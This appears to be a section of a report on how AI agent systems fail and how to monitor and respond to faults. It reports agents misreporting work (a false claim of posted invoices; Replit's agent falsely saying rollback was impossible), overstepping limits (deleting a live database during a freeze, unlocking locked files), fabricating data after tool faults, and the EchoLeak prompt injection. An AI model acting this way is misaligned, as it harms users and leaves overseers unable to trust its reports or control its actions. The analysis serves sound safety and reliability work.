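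## Model mistakes that turn a fault into harm

In the invoice case, an expired token and a faulty exception handler stopped the agent from posting anything, but the model reported that all 14 invoices had been posted. A more careful model might have checked why the tool had returned nothing. Because of the false message, nobody knew that the evening's work had not been done, which the bookkeeper could otherwise have fixed the next morning.

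### Whether a wrong decision is a fault

Model mistakes can reasonably count as accidental faults because they are unintended, common and harmful. Most of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues labelled "incorrect verification" began with a wrong decision or a fabrication. A taxonomy without a category for model mistakes would have to omit those runs or attribute them to some other part of the system.

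One argument against having a "model mistake" category is that these mistakes are hard to repair. An engineer can renew a token or correct an exception handler, but a model that misjudges a request may have no corrupted weights, and its output may not violate any written specification. The remedy is to retrain the model, which few deployers can do, or to limit what the agent may do on its own. Investigators may also be tempted to label anything they can't explain a "model mistake", such as the odd answers from Claude in August 2025 that turned out to come from the serving system.

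A deployer's inability to repair the model is a weak reason to leave its mistakes out of a catalogue of faults, because a deployer can't repair a payment provider's outage either, and outages clearly belong in the catalogue. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, a wrong decision is a failure of the model and an external fault for the scaffolding, which can check the decision or restrict its effects.

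The missing specification is a more serious difficulty. If a user writes "clear out the old customers" and the agent deletes everyone who hasn't ordered for two years, two coders could easily disagree about whether the model made a mistake. A sensible rule is to record a model mistake only if the coder can say what the agent should have decided, given the information it had at the time.

### Malfunction and insufficiency in cars

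Vehicle safety has separate standards for the two kinds of problem. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electrical or electronic systems, whether from a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the intended function isn't good enough for the situation.

An automatic braking system might fail to distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky, even though its camera, computer and software all work as designed. In ISO 21448's terms, the bright sky is a triggering condition. The system has an insufficiency of performance if it can't make out the lorry, or an insufficiency of specification if its designers never considered white lorries.

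| Event in an agent system | Malfunction? | Insufficiency? |
|---|---|---|
| The exception handler discards a rejection | Yes | No |
| A flipped bit turns a stored payment of 1,500 into 3,548 | Yes | No |
| The model reads "1.500" as one and a half | No | Yes, of performance |
| Nobody decided what the agent should do when a search finds nothing | No | Yes, of specification |
| The model treats a truncated result as complete | Yes, in the tool | Perhaps, in the model |

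The distinction suits agents because it puts model mistakes in a separate category without treating the model as defective, and because it suggests realistic remedies. A car maker can address an insufficiency by improving the function or restricting when it operates. Similarly, a deployer can use a better model or give the agent less authority.

The fit is poor in other ways. A car maker can specify the roads, speeds and weather that a function is meant for, but an agent's user can type any request. An agent may also succeed at a request once and fail at the same request later, so its insufficiency often has to be described as a failure rate. And "insufficient" is the wrong word for a model that can follow an instruction but disregards it. Anthropic's later account of its evaluation incidents, which attributes them partly to recklessness in the models, describes something closer to this.

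### From an unavailable tool to a bad answer

In Ezell and colleagues' framework, a model's mistake, or cognitive error, is the most immediate cause of an incident and results from system and contextual factors. System factors are choices about training, prompts and scaffolding that make an agent prone to failure. Contextual factors are conditions in a particular deployment, such as an ambiguous task or a broken tool. The framework borrows from the study of human error in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's mistake back through working conditions and supervision to the airline's practices.

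In one example from Ezell and colleagues, a customer support agent normally looks up a customer's orders before giving advice. When a rate limit blocks the lookup, the agent gives generic advice instead. The rate limit is a contextual factor. They group cognitive errors under four functions, and the table gives an invented example for each.

| Function | Possible error after the blocked lookup |
|---|---|
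| Observation | The agent overlooks the rate-limit message |
| Understanding | It concludes that the customer has never ordered anything |
| Decision-making | It knows that the lookup failed but doesn't tell the customer |
| Action execution | It tries again but sends a malformed request |

Some of these labels can be wrong because of a system factor. If the scaffolding discards the rate-limit message, the agent never sees it, and an investigator who records an observation error is blaming the model for a scaffolding bug. Giving generic advice may also be a good response, as long as the agent explains why it is doing so.

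Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" to mean flaws in observable behaviour, without implying a human-like mind. It can be hard to tell which of the four functions failed. A model's written reasoning helps, but it doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer. Their case study is EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose private data. They couldn't determine from public information whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and obeyed anyway.

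### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, the software-business community he founded. SaaStr reported losing 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent deleted the database after nine days of work, during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. Lemkin had repeated his instructions many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters.

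According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands after some database queries returned empty results. Replit's apps used a single database for development and live data, so the commands reached the live records. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. In a post of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback did work, although Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

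Two days later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by NDTV that the agent had deleted production data. He called this "unacceptable" and promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. According to The Stack, Masad also said that Replit had backups and could restore a whole project with one click. The Stack criticised Lemkin for accepting the agent's claim about rollback so readily.

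The agent's explanations of its own behaviour are much weaker evidence than these statements. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying it "panicked instead of thinking". A model generates such an answer from the conversation so far, and the agent's false answer about rollback was generated the same way. Even the claim that empty queries played a role may come from the agent's account, since Fortune lists panicking over them among the agent's admissions when questioned.

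*Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a later summary with AI-generated text in the OECD's incident monitor, introduced another error by describing the data loss as permanent. Anyone who relied on that entry to measure harm would overstate the harm.

### Three repairs for one deletion

An investigator could reasonably file the deletion under any of three labels, and each would send a different person to fix a different thing.

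| Label | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Permission error | An agent doing development work could change live data | Separate the two databases |
| Model mistake | The agent ignored the freeze, deleted data and misinformed the user | Retrain or replace the model, or give it better information |
| Missing safeguard | No software enforced the freeze or held back the deletion | Block changes during a freeze, require approval for deletions, keep tested backups |

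Replit announced changes of all three kinds. It separated the databases, gave the agent access to documentation about recovery, improved its restore system and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and discuss. None of these could replace the others. Separate databases protect live records from deletion, while better documentation helps prevent false advice about recovery. The planning mode prevents changes only when the user has switched it on, and SaaStr doubts that it enforces a freeze.

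"Permission error" is also a slightly misleading label, because Replit had built the product so that preview and live apps shared a database. Lemkin hadn't realised this, so to him it looked like a wrong setting. It was a design flaw if the test is what the people responsible for the setting intended.

The separation is also incomplete. According to Replit's current documentation, publishing an app applies structural changes from the development database to the production one, including deleted tables. An agent that deletes a table during development could therefore destroy live data if the user publishes without noticing the deletion. Replit's *Data recovery* page describes how to restore lost data, but customers on the Core plan have only seven days of history.

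### How one empty result spreads

Suppose that the invoice agent asks a database which invoices from a supplier are unpaid. The database times out, and the scaffolding returns an empty list. The agent can turn this into lasting harm in four steps:

1. It takes the empty list as a fact: the supplier has no unpaid invoices.
2. It acts on that fact and closes the supplier's account.
3. It saves a note that the account is settled.
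4. A second agent reads the note and leaves the supplier out of next month's payment plan.

The evidence disappears early in this sequence. At the first step, the trace still shows a call that took 30 seconds and returned nothing, which might make someone suspicious, but the second agent sees only a confidently worded sentence in the notes. Repair also becomes harder. A retry would have been enough at the start, but by the end somebody has to reopen an account, correct a note and check every plan that relied on it.

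Extra agents therefore provide less protection than one might expect. If three agents each had an independent 50% chance of catching the mistake, it would get past all of them with probability

$$(1 - 0.5)^3 = 0.125$$

But if only the first agent can see the evidence, the probability stays at 0.5 no matter how many agents read the note. The scaffolding could prevent much of this by returning "unknown" when a query fails and "none" only when it succeeds and finds nothing, and by storing that status with the note.

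### Experiments with broken tools

Several research groups have broken tools on purpose to see how agents react. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks that used real files and databases and a local web server. In each test run, they chose a tool call at which to introduce a fault, such as a locked database, a denied permission or a result with missing rows. Every task had another route to the answer.

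They graded 2,100 of these runs against known answers. A run counted as an "honest failure" if the agent gave no result or reported that the data was unavailable, and as a "fabrication" if the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value.

| Agent's model | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
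| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so it is hard to tell how an agent fails from its success rate alone. Kaynar and colleagues also ran the tasks without faults but don't report those results. Some of the failures, especially by the smallest model, might have happened even if the tools had worked.

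Partial results were the most dangerous fault, and agents fabricated in 38.3% of the runs that had them. In one case, a truncated read returned half the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of 32,000 when the true figure was 48,750. When the system denied permission, agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs and failed honestly in 78.1%. The true effect of partial results is probably larger, because in 84 of the 307 runs the fault changed nothing, for instance when the result had only one row. If all the fabrications came from the other 223 runs, their rate would be about 56%.

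To check that the content of the result caused the fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues kept the faulty call the same and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty one and 16.0% after an explicit denial. Each type of result had 324 runs, so the difference between empty results and denials could easily be due to chance.

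Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Their figures support only a weak version of this claim, since fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explains 3.8%. Most of the difference between fault types comes from one type, partial results. Fabrication rates range from 6% to 16% across the other eight types, compared with 6% to 26% across models.

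"Fabrication" is a harsh word for some of these answers. An agent that correctly adds up the rows it received hasn't invented anything, and if nothing in the result shows that rows are missing, the only fault is in the tool. But fabrication on partial results rose from 38% to 52% when agents didn't write out their reasoning before each action, so written reasoning had presumably helped some of them notice that results were incomplete.

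Instructing agents to report missing data honestly lowered the overall fabrication rate from 17.3% to 13.7% but didn't help with partial results, because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't detected. Using a second, stronger model to monitor for errors, together with code that compared the final answer with the tool results, lowered the overall rate to 10.8%, but the rate on partial results was still 32.1%.

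Recovery isn't always good behaviour. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on locked files, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. They count this as recovery, but in a company, an agent that unlocks a file for itself may be doing what the lock was meant to prevent.

Other experiments also find that agents often fail to cope with faults.

- Iannillo and colleagues ran 1,350 test cases with two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model and three kinds of scaffolding. Faults, most of them permanent, cut the average score for task completion from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the 20-billion-parameter one.
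- Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, recorded agents' real tool calls and replayed them with one of 12 faults added. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures were confident uses of wrong tool outputs, not crashes. The faults include poisoned tool descriptions, so the scores don't measure accidents alone.

Clearer error messages might help, but only up to a point. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites an audit of MCP servers in which structured fields flagged 18 of 21 deliberately triggered failures but never gave the cause or a way to fix it.

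These rates apply only once a tool has failed. If a tool fails in 2% of an agent's runs, and the agent fabricates in 17.3% of those, the share of runs with a false answer for this reason is

$$0.02 \times 0.173 \approx 0.0035$$

or about 1 in 290. An agent that handles a thousand tasks a day would give three or four such answers daily. The 2% is invented, and a deployer would have to measure the real rate for its own tools.

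### Mistakes in teams of agents

MAST is the best-known catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems, and Wang, Wen and colleagues used it for their symptom labels. Cemri, Pan and colleagues built it from a close reading of 150 traces (*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, 2025). Human annotators agreed with each other with a kappa of 0.88. A language model then helped extend the labelling to 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, and its agreement with the human labels was 0.77.

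| Group | Share of failures | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44% | Repeating steps 15.7%, not recognising that the task is finished 12.4%, disobeying the task 11.8%, losing context 2.8%, disobeying a role 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32% | Acting against its own reasoning 13.2%, drifting off the task 7.4%, guessing instead of asking 6.8%, restarting the conversation 2.2%, ignoring another agent 1.9%, withholding information 0.85% |
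| Task verification | 24% | Incorrect checks 9.1%, missing or incomplete checks 8.2%, stopping too early 6.2% |

The 14 percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of all recorded failures, not of runs. They also depend on which systems the researchers chose. For example, AppWorld often stopped too early, while OpenManus tended to repeat steps.

The evidence behind MAST grew over three versions in 2025. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the March version, which covered five frameworks and 150 tasks. The April version covered seven frameworks and over 200 tasks, and the October version added most of the traces. All three versions have 14 failure modes in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier shares of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for the groups, and none has moved by more than five percentage points.

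The first group was renamed from "specification issues" to "system design issues", which shifts the blame from whoever wrote the request to whoever built the system. The change is supported by an example in which the multi-agent system ChatDev was asked for a Wordle game and wrote one with a fixed word list, then did so again when the request explicitly ruled out a fixed list.

Cemri and colleagues argue that better models alone won't remove these failures. Without changing the model, they raised ChatDev's task success by 9.4% with clearer roles for its agents, and by 15.6% with a check of the overall goal. But in MetaGPT, another such system, GPT-4o had 39% fewer "system design" failures than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the same scaffolding, so failures with that label depend partly on the model.

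Automatic labelling adds some uncertainty. When Kaynar and colleagues used two language models to sort runs into behavioural categories such as "retry loop" and "drift", agreement between the models was only 0.58 (kappa). It rose to 0.91 when they judged the same runs by comparing the answer with the known result. The models used for both tasks came from the same company and might share some errors, but the gap suggests that it is much easier to agree on whether an agent failed than on the type of failure.

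### Correct actions that add up to an outage

In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro imagines three agents responding to a slow database. One doubles its capacity, another sees spare capacity and starts merging database servers to save money, and the third sends more traffic through the database. Two minutes later the database is down, although each agent did what its designers intended and none logged an error.

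A simple model shows how two sensible rules can conflict. Let utilisation be the load divided by the capacity. A performance agent doubles capacity when utilisation exceeds 80%, and a cost agent halves it when utilisation falls below 50%. With a load of 85 and a capacity of 100, utilisation is 85%, so the performance agent raises capacity to 200. Utilisation falls to 42.5%, and the cost agent cuts capacity back to 100. The cycle then starts again. This happens at any starting utilisation $u$ between 80% and 100%, because

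$$0.8 < u < 1 \quad \Rightarrow \quad 0.4 < \frac{u}{2} < 0.5$$

Each agent would pass a test on its own.

Vaccaro's scenario is hypothetical, and the three real outages he cites, at Amazon, Microsoft and Cloudflare in 2025, involved ordinary automation. Not all of them show correct parts combining badly. By his description, the Microsoft outage began with faulty metadata and involved a dormant bug, both conventional faults. The Amazon outage is a closer example, because one system applied an old configuration late and overwrote a newer one just as a clean-up process was removing the old one.

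In ISO 21448's terms, the utilisation loop is an insufficiency of specification, because nobody specified how the two agents should behave together. The company could lower the cost agent's threshold to 40% or give one agent sole control of capacity. Retraining either model would not help, since each made the right decision under its own rules. If a different team owns each agent, though, it may be nobody's job to compare the rules.

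## Monitoring signals for each kind of fault

The two agents that keep doubling and halving a database's capacity never log an error, but someone watching the history of capacity changes would see the cycle within minutes if they knew how many changes were too many. A monitoring plan specifies in advance, for each class of fault, the signal to watch, where it appears, the threshold for an alert, and who receives the alert.

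The table is a plan for the invoice agent. The thresholds are invented, and a real team would have to set its own.

| Class of fault | Signal | Where it appears | Threshold | Who receives the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and serving | GPU error codes 48 and 79 | Provider's hardware log | Any occurrence | Provider's on-call engineer |
| Hardware and serving | Timeouts and server errors | Trace of the model call | Three times the usual hourly rate | Agent's on-call engineer |
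| Software bug | Tool calls that break the tool's schema | Trace of the tool call | 1% of calls | Scaffolding developers |
| Software bug | The same call repeated in one run | Trace of the whole run | Five repeats | Scaffolding developers |
| Configuration error | "Unauthorised" response from a service | Log of network requests | Any occurrence | Owner of the credential |
| Configuration error | Expiry date of a token | Credential store | 14 days ahead | Owner of the credential and a deputy |
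| Degradation | Score on a fixed set of old tasks | Evaluation log | 5 points below the score at launch | Agent's owner |
| Degradation | Rows returned by a routine query | Tool log | Half the usual number | Owner of the data source |
| Model mistake | Agent's report doesn't match the ledger | Reconciliation log | Any mismatch | Bookkeeper and agent's owner |
| Model mistake | Grader judges that the task wasn't done | Evaluation log | 2% of a day's runs | Agent's owner |

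The table lists signals for each fault, but an operator sees the signal first and has to infer the fault. Most signals have several possible causes. A timeout could come from a failing GPU, an overloaded service or a bug that sends very large requests. Association rules can suggest where to look first, but the person who receives the alert may still have to pass it on to someone else.

A threshold that suits one agent can be useless for another. Suppose that 1% of model calls normally time out, independently of each other, and that an alert goes out when an hour's timeouts reach three times the usual number. If the usual number is $\lambda$, the chance of a false alarm in any hour is

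$$P(X \ge 3\lambda) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{3\lambda - 1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!}$$

The rule produces about eight false alarms a year for an agent that makes 400 calls an hour ($\lambda = 4$), and about two a day for an agent that makes 100 calls an hour ($\lambda = 1$).

Official guidance doesn't yet supply such numbers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Most of the signals in the table would fall under functionality or operations. Workshop participants wanted performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and they asked who should do the monitoring and who should fix any problems found. One said that "it's often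 unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Rao and colleagues set out to document these gaps, so their publication is more useful as a list of unsolved problems than as a procedure.

### Signals that code can check and signals that need a grader

Ordinary code can check error codes, schema violations, latency, token counts and repeated calls. These signals take little enough computation to collect on every run, and two engineers will get the same answer from the same log. They also catch some strange failures, such as token storms, in which the output is unusually long and the recorded reason for stopping is the length limit.

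None of these checks would catch a valid payment call with the wrong amount. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), standard error monitoring also "stays green" when an agent chooses a plausible but wrong tool, or stops early and reports success. Someone has to look at the whole run to see the problem.

A grader, either a person or another model, has to decide whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether its claims match the tool results. Human graders are slow and expensive, and Rao and colleagues cite a paper warning that human reviewers may not keep up with live systems. Correct answers to compare against are often late, expensive or unavailable. A model can grade every run, but its grades also need checking.

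Developers can move some checks from the grader to ordinary code. A grader has to interpret the invoice agent's statement "I have posted all 14 invoices", but if the scaffolding also requires a numeric field for invoices posted, a short script can compare that number with the ledger. Tasks such as summarising a contract have no ledger to check against, so it makes sense to save the grader for those.

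### One failed tool call in a trace

A trace is the ordered record of an agent's model calls, tool calls, inputs, outputs and errors. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, builds traces from spans. Each span records one operation's name, start time, end time and attributes. Spans can nest, so the span for a whole run contains the spans for its steps.

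OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* specifies the names. The span for a run begins with `invoke_agent`, followed by the agent's name. A model call, according to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, takes the name of the operation and the model. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that version 1.41 of the conventions also requires the tool's name in an `execute_tool` span. On the evening when the access token expired, the invoice agent's trace might look like this, with invented numbers:

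| Step | Span | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | `invoke_agent invoice-poster` | Agent version, 6 seconds, no error |
| Model call | `chat` and the model's name | 2,900 input tokens, 610 output tokens, stopped to call a tool |
| Tool call | `execute_tool post_invoices` | 0.3 seconds, possibly an error |
| Model call | `chat` and the model's name | 3,520 input tokens, 60 output tokens, stopped normally |

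Whether the tool span records an error depends on where the developer put the tracing code. OpenTelemetry requires the `error.type` attribute when an operation ends in an error, with a value such as "timeout" or the service's own error code. If the tracing code surrounds the network request, it records the accounting service's rejection. If it surrounds the whole tool function, the faulty exception handler catches the error first and the tracing code receives only the empty result, so the span looks like a success.

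The duration is still a clue, because posting 14 invoices normally takes longer than 0.3 seconds. The best evidence would be the text of the messages, which would show an empty result followed by a claim of success. But OpenTelemetry records messages and system instructions only if someone opts in, so by default the trace would show that the model wrote 60 tokens, but not the text.

The conventions have separate fields for the model the agent requested and the model that answered, which could show that a provider substituted a different model, if the provider reports it honestly. They also have a field for the agent's version, so an engineer can check whether failures began with a release.

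OpenTelemetry gives the conventions the status "Development", although a few general attributes, such as `error.type`, are already stable. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the conventions now have their own repository, and TrueFoundry, an AI infrastructure vendor, reports that they are still in development there. Many frameworks may not follow them closely anyway. In its summary of *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, says that today's frameworks "do not consistently generate the records enterprises need".

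### Records for an investigation

An alert needs only enough data to show that something is wrong, while an investigator may need to reconstruct the whole run. Ezell and colleagues therefore distinguish what developers and deployers should include in an incident report from what they should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Kind of record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
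|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and each scaffolding component, with timestamps and anonymised identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, settings such as temperature and random seed | Documentation, and a log of changes to training, scaffolding and other components |
| Tools | Version, permitted actions, access requirements | Attempted calls, results, errors, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

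The tool's state is easy to overlook, but checking it would have revealed the fault in the invoice case. The ledger was the same before and after the run, which contradicts the agent's report even if the trace contains no error.

Complete logs contain whatever the agent received from users and documents, which can include medical details, bank accounts and trade secrets. Removing names doesn't fully solve this. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help a third party identify its user. Privacy law or a contract may also bar a company from sharing logs with an outside investigator, and Ezell and colleagues add that uncertainty over liability discourages companies from documenting incidents at all.

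They suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation needs longer. They point to Anthropic as a model, which in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a policy violation. Thirty days would be too short for some silent failures. Wu's personal assistant had faults that lasted 60 days or more, so the records of how they began would have been deleted before anyone understood the faults. Some customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing, which may make a full investigation impossible.

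Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent makes purchases or helps with financial decisions. This limits how much private data a company stores, but the data kept longest is also the most sensitive. A company could reduce the privacy risk by keeping error codes, versions and row counts for a long time and the full text only briefly. The long-term records would show when many faults began, but not why a model misread a document.

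### Stopping an agent before it acts

Reviewing logs the next morning is too late to stop a payment. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in September 2025, proposes automated monitors that track an agent's behaviour as it happens, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or alert a person. The proposal mainly concerns agents that can work through several steps on their own, because their errors can compound.

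How much monitoring an agent needs depends on three factors. The stakes, or how serious a failure could be, are high if the agent handles sensitive financial data or can alter critical code, and low if it schedules meetings or summarises text. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action. Partnership on AI lists payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in less predictable ways than one with a fixed workflow.

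For the invoice agent, this suggests different checks for different actions:

- Before it makes a payment, code compares the amount and account number with the invoice and the supplier's record, and holds the payment if they differ.
- After it posts an entry to the ledger, which the bookkeeper can reverse, a script checks the totals that evening.
- When it drafts a summary for the bookkeeper to read, a grader looks at a small sample each week.

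Partnership on AI recommends layering checks before an action, during it and across several steps, because no single control catches everything.

The factors are harder to apply than they look in the examples. A sent internal reminder is irreversible but hardly matters, while a wrong medical summary can be serious even though it is reversible until a doctor acts on it. Reversibility also depends on the deployment. Deleting a database is irreversible without a backup but only a nuisance with a tested one, so a company can sometimes benefit more from a backup than from another monitor. Partnership on AI's tables are illustrative and don't include a method for combining the factors into a decision.

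Monitoring also costs money. Partnership on AI says it can add costs comparable to those of deploying the agent. A cheaper option is to restrict what the agent may do. Srikumar, who leads the organisation's AI safety programme, replies that relying on constraints alone assumes that someone can predict the failures. This is a fair argument for monitoring, but it applies to monitors too. A rule that flags an expired token will not detect a missing row, so a plan also needs some signals that don't depend on predicting a particular fault, such as whether the agent's report matches the ledger.

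### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a company's agents complete 10,000 runs a day and 50 of them are faulty. A detector catches 90% of the faulty runs and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. It raises 45 correct alarms and 199 false ones, for a total of 244. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 50}{0.9 \times 50 + 0.02 \times 9{,}950} = \frac{45}{244} \approx 18\%$$

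The detector raises false alarms on only 2% of good runs, but there are 199 times as many good runs as faulty ones. To make half the alarms real, the developers would have to cut that rate to about 0.45% without missing any more faults.

At five minutes each, 244 alarms take about 20 hours to review, which is more than two people can do in a working day. People who receive four false alarms for every real one may also start to ignore the alarms. Still, the detector is far better than chance, since a reviewer who picked 244 runs at random would find one or two faulty runs instead of 45.

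If an alarm only adds a run to a list, 199 false alarms waste time, but if it halts the agent, they interrupt 199 customers whose tasks were going well. This is a good reason to halt only before high-stakes or irreversible actions. If 500 of the 10,000 runs involve a payment and faults are equally common among them, a detector applied only to those runs raises about 12 alarms a day. The proportion of real alarms is still 18%, but one person can check all 12 in a morning.

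Grouping alarms also helps, because a single fault, such as an expired token, could cause all 45 correct alarms. OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the number of distinct `error.type` values small, which makes it easier to group failures by error, tool and model version. An engineer can then investigate 45 identical errors together. Model mistakes are less likely to group this neatly, since the same misjudgement can appear in very different words.

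### Automated diagnosis

Several groups are trying to automate the search for the step where a failed run went wrong. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* introduces AgentRx, an open-source framework that diagnoses failed runs and keeps an auditable log of its reasons. In Microsoft's experiments, AgentRx located the failure correctly 23.6 percentage points more often than methods that only prompt a language model, and it improved root-cause attribution by 22.9%.

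These gains show progress, but an engineer also needs to know how often the tool is right. A rise of 23.6 points from 20% would bring its accuracy to 43.6%, while the same rise from 60% would bring it to 83.6%. Locating a step is also a different task from naming a class. A random guess is right 2% of the time among 50 steps and 10% of the time among ten classes. An answer that misses by one step may still save an engineer most of the work, although a strict test would count it as wrong.

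Earlier results give some reason for caution about automatic diagnosis. In tests by Islam and colleagues, automatic labels for kinds of failure often differed from human labels, and in tests by Kaynar and colleagues, automatic labels often differed from each other. Symptoms also tend to appear long after the fault, so a tool that attributes a failure to the last few steps would often pick the wrong step.

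A tool that reads only the agent's trace can also identify only causes that left evidence there. If a corrupted weight on the provider's server changes a digit in a payment, nothing in the trace would contradict a diagnosis of "model mistake". To measure this weakness, researchers could introduce known faults at known steps, including faults in the serving system, and count how often a tool identifies the right class of fault. A team that has not run a similar test on its own agent would be wise to treat an automated diagnosis as a hypothesis for a person to check.

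### When the monitor shares the fault

A monitor often depends on the system it watches. A full disk can stop an agent from saving its work and the logger from recording the failure. In Wu's similar case, backups and diagnostic tools were blocked. If monitoring fails along with the agent, a lack of alerts is not evidence that the system is working.

Changes to the monitoring software can also hide faults. According to Greptime, version 1.37 of the OpenTelemetry conventions replaced the attribute `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. After such an upgrade, an alert rule that counts errors under the old name would find none, and the system would appear to be free of errors. OpenTelemetry reduces this risk by specifying that existing tools should keep the old names unless a user opts in to the new ones.

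A grader that runs on the same model as the agent raises a subtler problem. Suppose that 5% of an agent's runs contain a mistake and that a grader with different weaknesses misses 10% of them. Mistakes then get through in 0.5% of runs. Now suppose that half the mistakes come from a misreading that the agent and grader share, so the grader misses all of those. The rate becomes

$$0.05 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1) = 0.0275$$

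or 2.75%, more than five times as high.

Using a grader model from another provider would have helped with Anthropic's three serving bugs, which did not affect other companies' models. It helps less when the evidence is misleading. If a tool returns only half the rows of a table, two unrelated models can add them up and get the same wrong total. In that case, the grader needs another source of information, such as the ledger or an independent row count, more than a different model.

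The usual remedy for broken logging is an alarm that goes off when an expected message doesn't arrive. For example, a small program on another machine can alert the administrator if no completed run has appeared by 8 p.m. The message should come from a finished task, not a heartbeat, to guard against gray failure. The team could also test the whole path once a month by giving the agent an expired token on a test account and checking that the alert reaches the right person, since the previous recipient may have changed jobs.

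People can also read a random sample of runs that raised no alarm. In the example of 10,000 runs, the detector misses 5 faults a day among 9,756 unflagged runs, so someone who reads 20 of those runs a day would find a missed fault about once every 14 weeks. Planted faults give a much quicker estimate of what the detector misses, but only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

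## Responding to a fault once it is found

Responding to a fault means limiting the damage, restoring the service, repairing the fault's effects and removing its cause, and these jobs may fall to four different people. Suppose an alert about the invoice agent's expired token reaches the person who can renew it. A new token lets the agent work again tomorrow, but tonight's 14 invoices are still missing from the ledger, the bookkeeper still believes the false report, and the exception handler will hide the next rejection.

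### Matching the response to the fault

| Fault | Usual response | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Transient fault, such as a dropped connection | Retry after a short delay | The service is down, or a repeated action has side effects |
| Bad release of a model, prompt or tool | Rollback | The old version can't read data that the new one has written |
| Wrong setting or credential | Correct it, then test it again | Nobody knows which value was intended |
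| Degradation | Fallback model or reduced service | The fallback makes mistakes of its own |
| Harmful action | Suspend the agent and have a person review its work | The harm is already irreversible |

A rollback returns software, settings or stored data to an earlier version. In April 2022, a configuration change disrupted Gmail's traffic handling and delayed some customers' email. Google's engineers rolled the change back and restored the service within 65 minutes, according to an incident report reproduced in *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026). They could do this without fully understanding what the change had broken, but they needed an earlier version that worked. A test environment that has had an open internet connection since it was built has no correct version to return to, so someone has to correct the setting and then check the connection.

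Restoring an earlier version of the code also doesn't reverse a payment the agent has already made. Actions that can't be undone call for a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets their effects, such as issuing a refund or sending a customer a correction. This is rarely a perfect reversal. For example, a customer who receives a correction has still read the first message.

Reducing service can be better than switching to a fallback model if the developers have never tested their prompts on the fallback. For instance, the invoice agent could prepare the entries and leave the bookkeeper to post them.

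### Retries and repeated payments

If an agent makes 40 tool calls, and each independently succeeds 99.5% of the time, the probability that all of them succeed is

$$0.995^{40} \approx 0.82$$

Now suppose that the scaffolding retries each failed call once, and that the retry is also independent. Both attempts fail with probability $0.005^2 = 0.000025$, so the probability that the whole run succeeds rises to

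$$(1 - 0.000025)^{40} \approx 0.999$$

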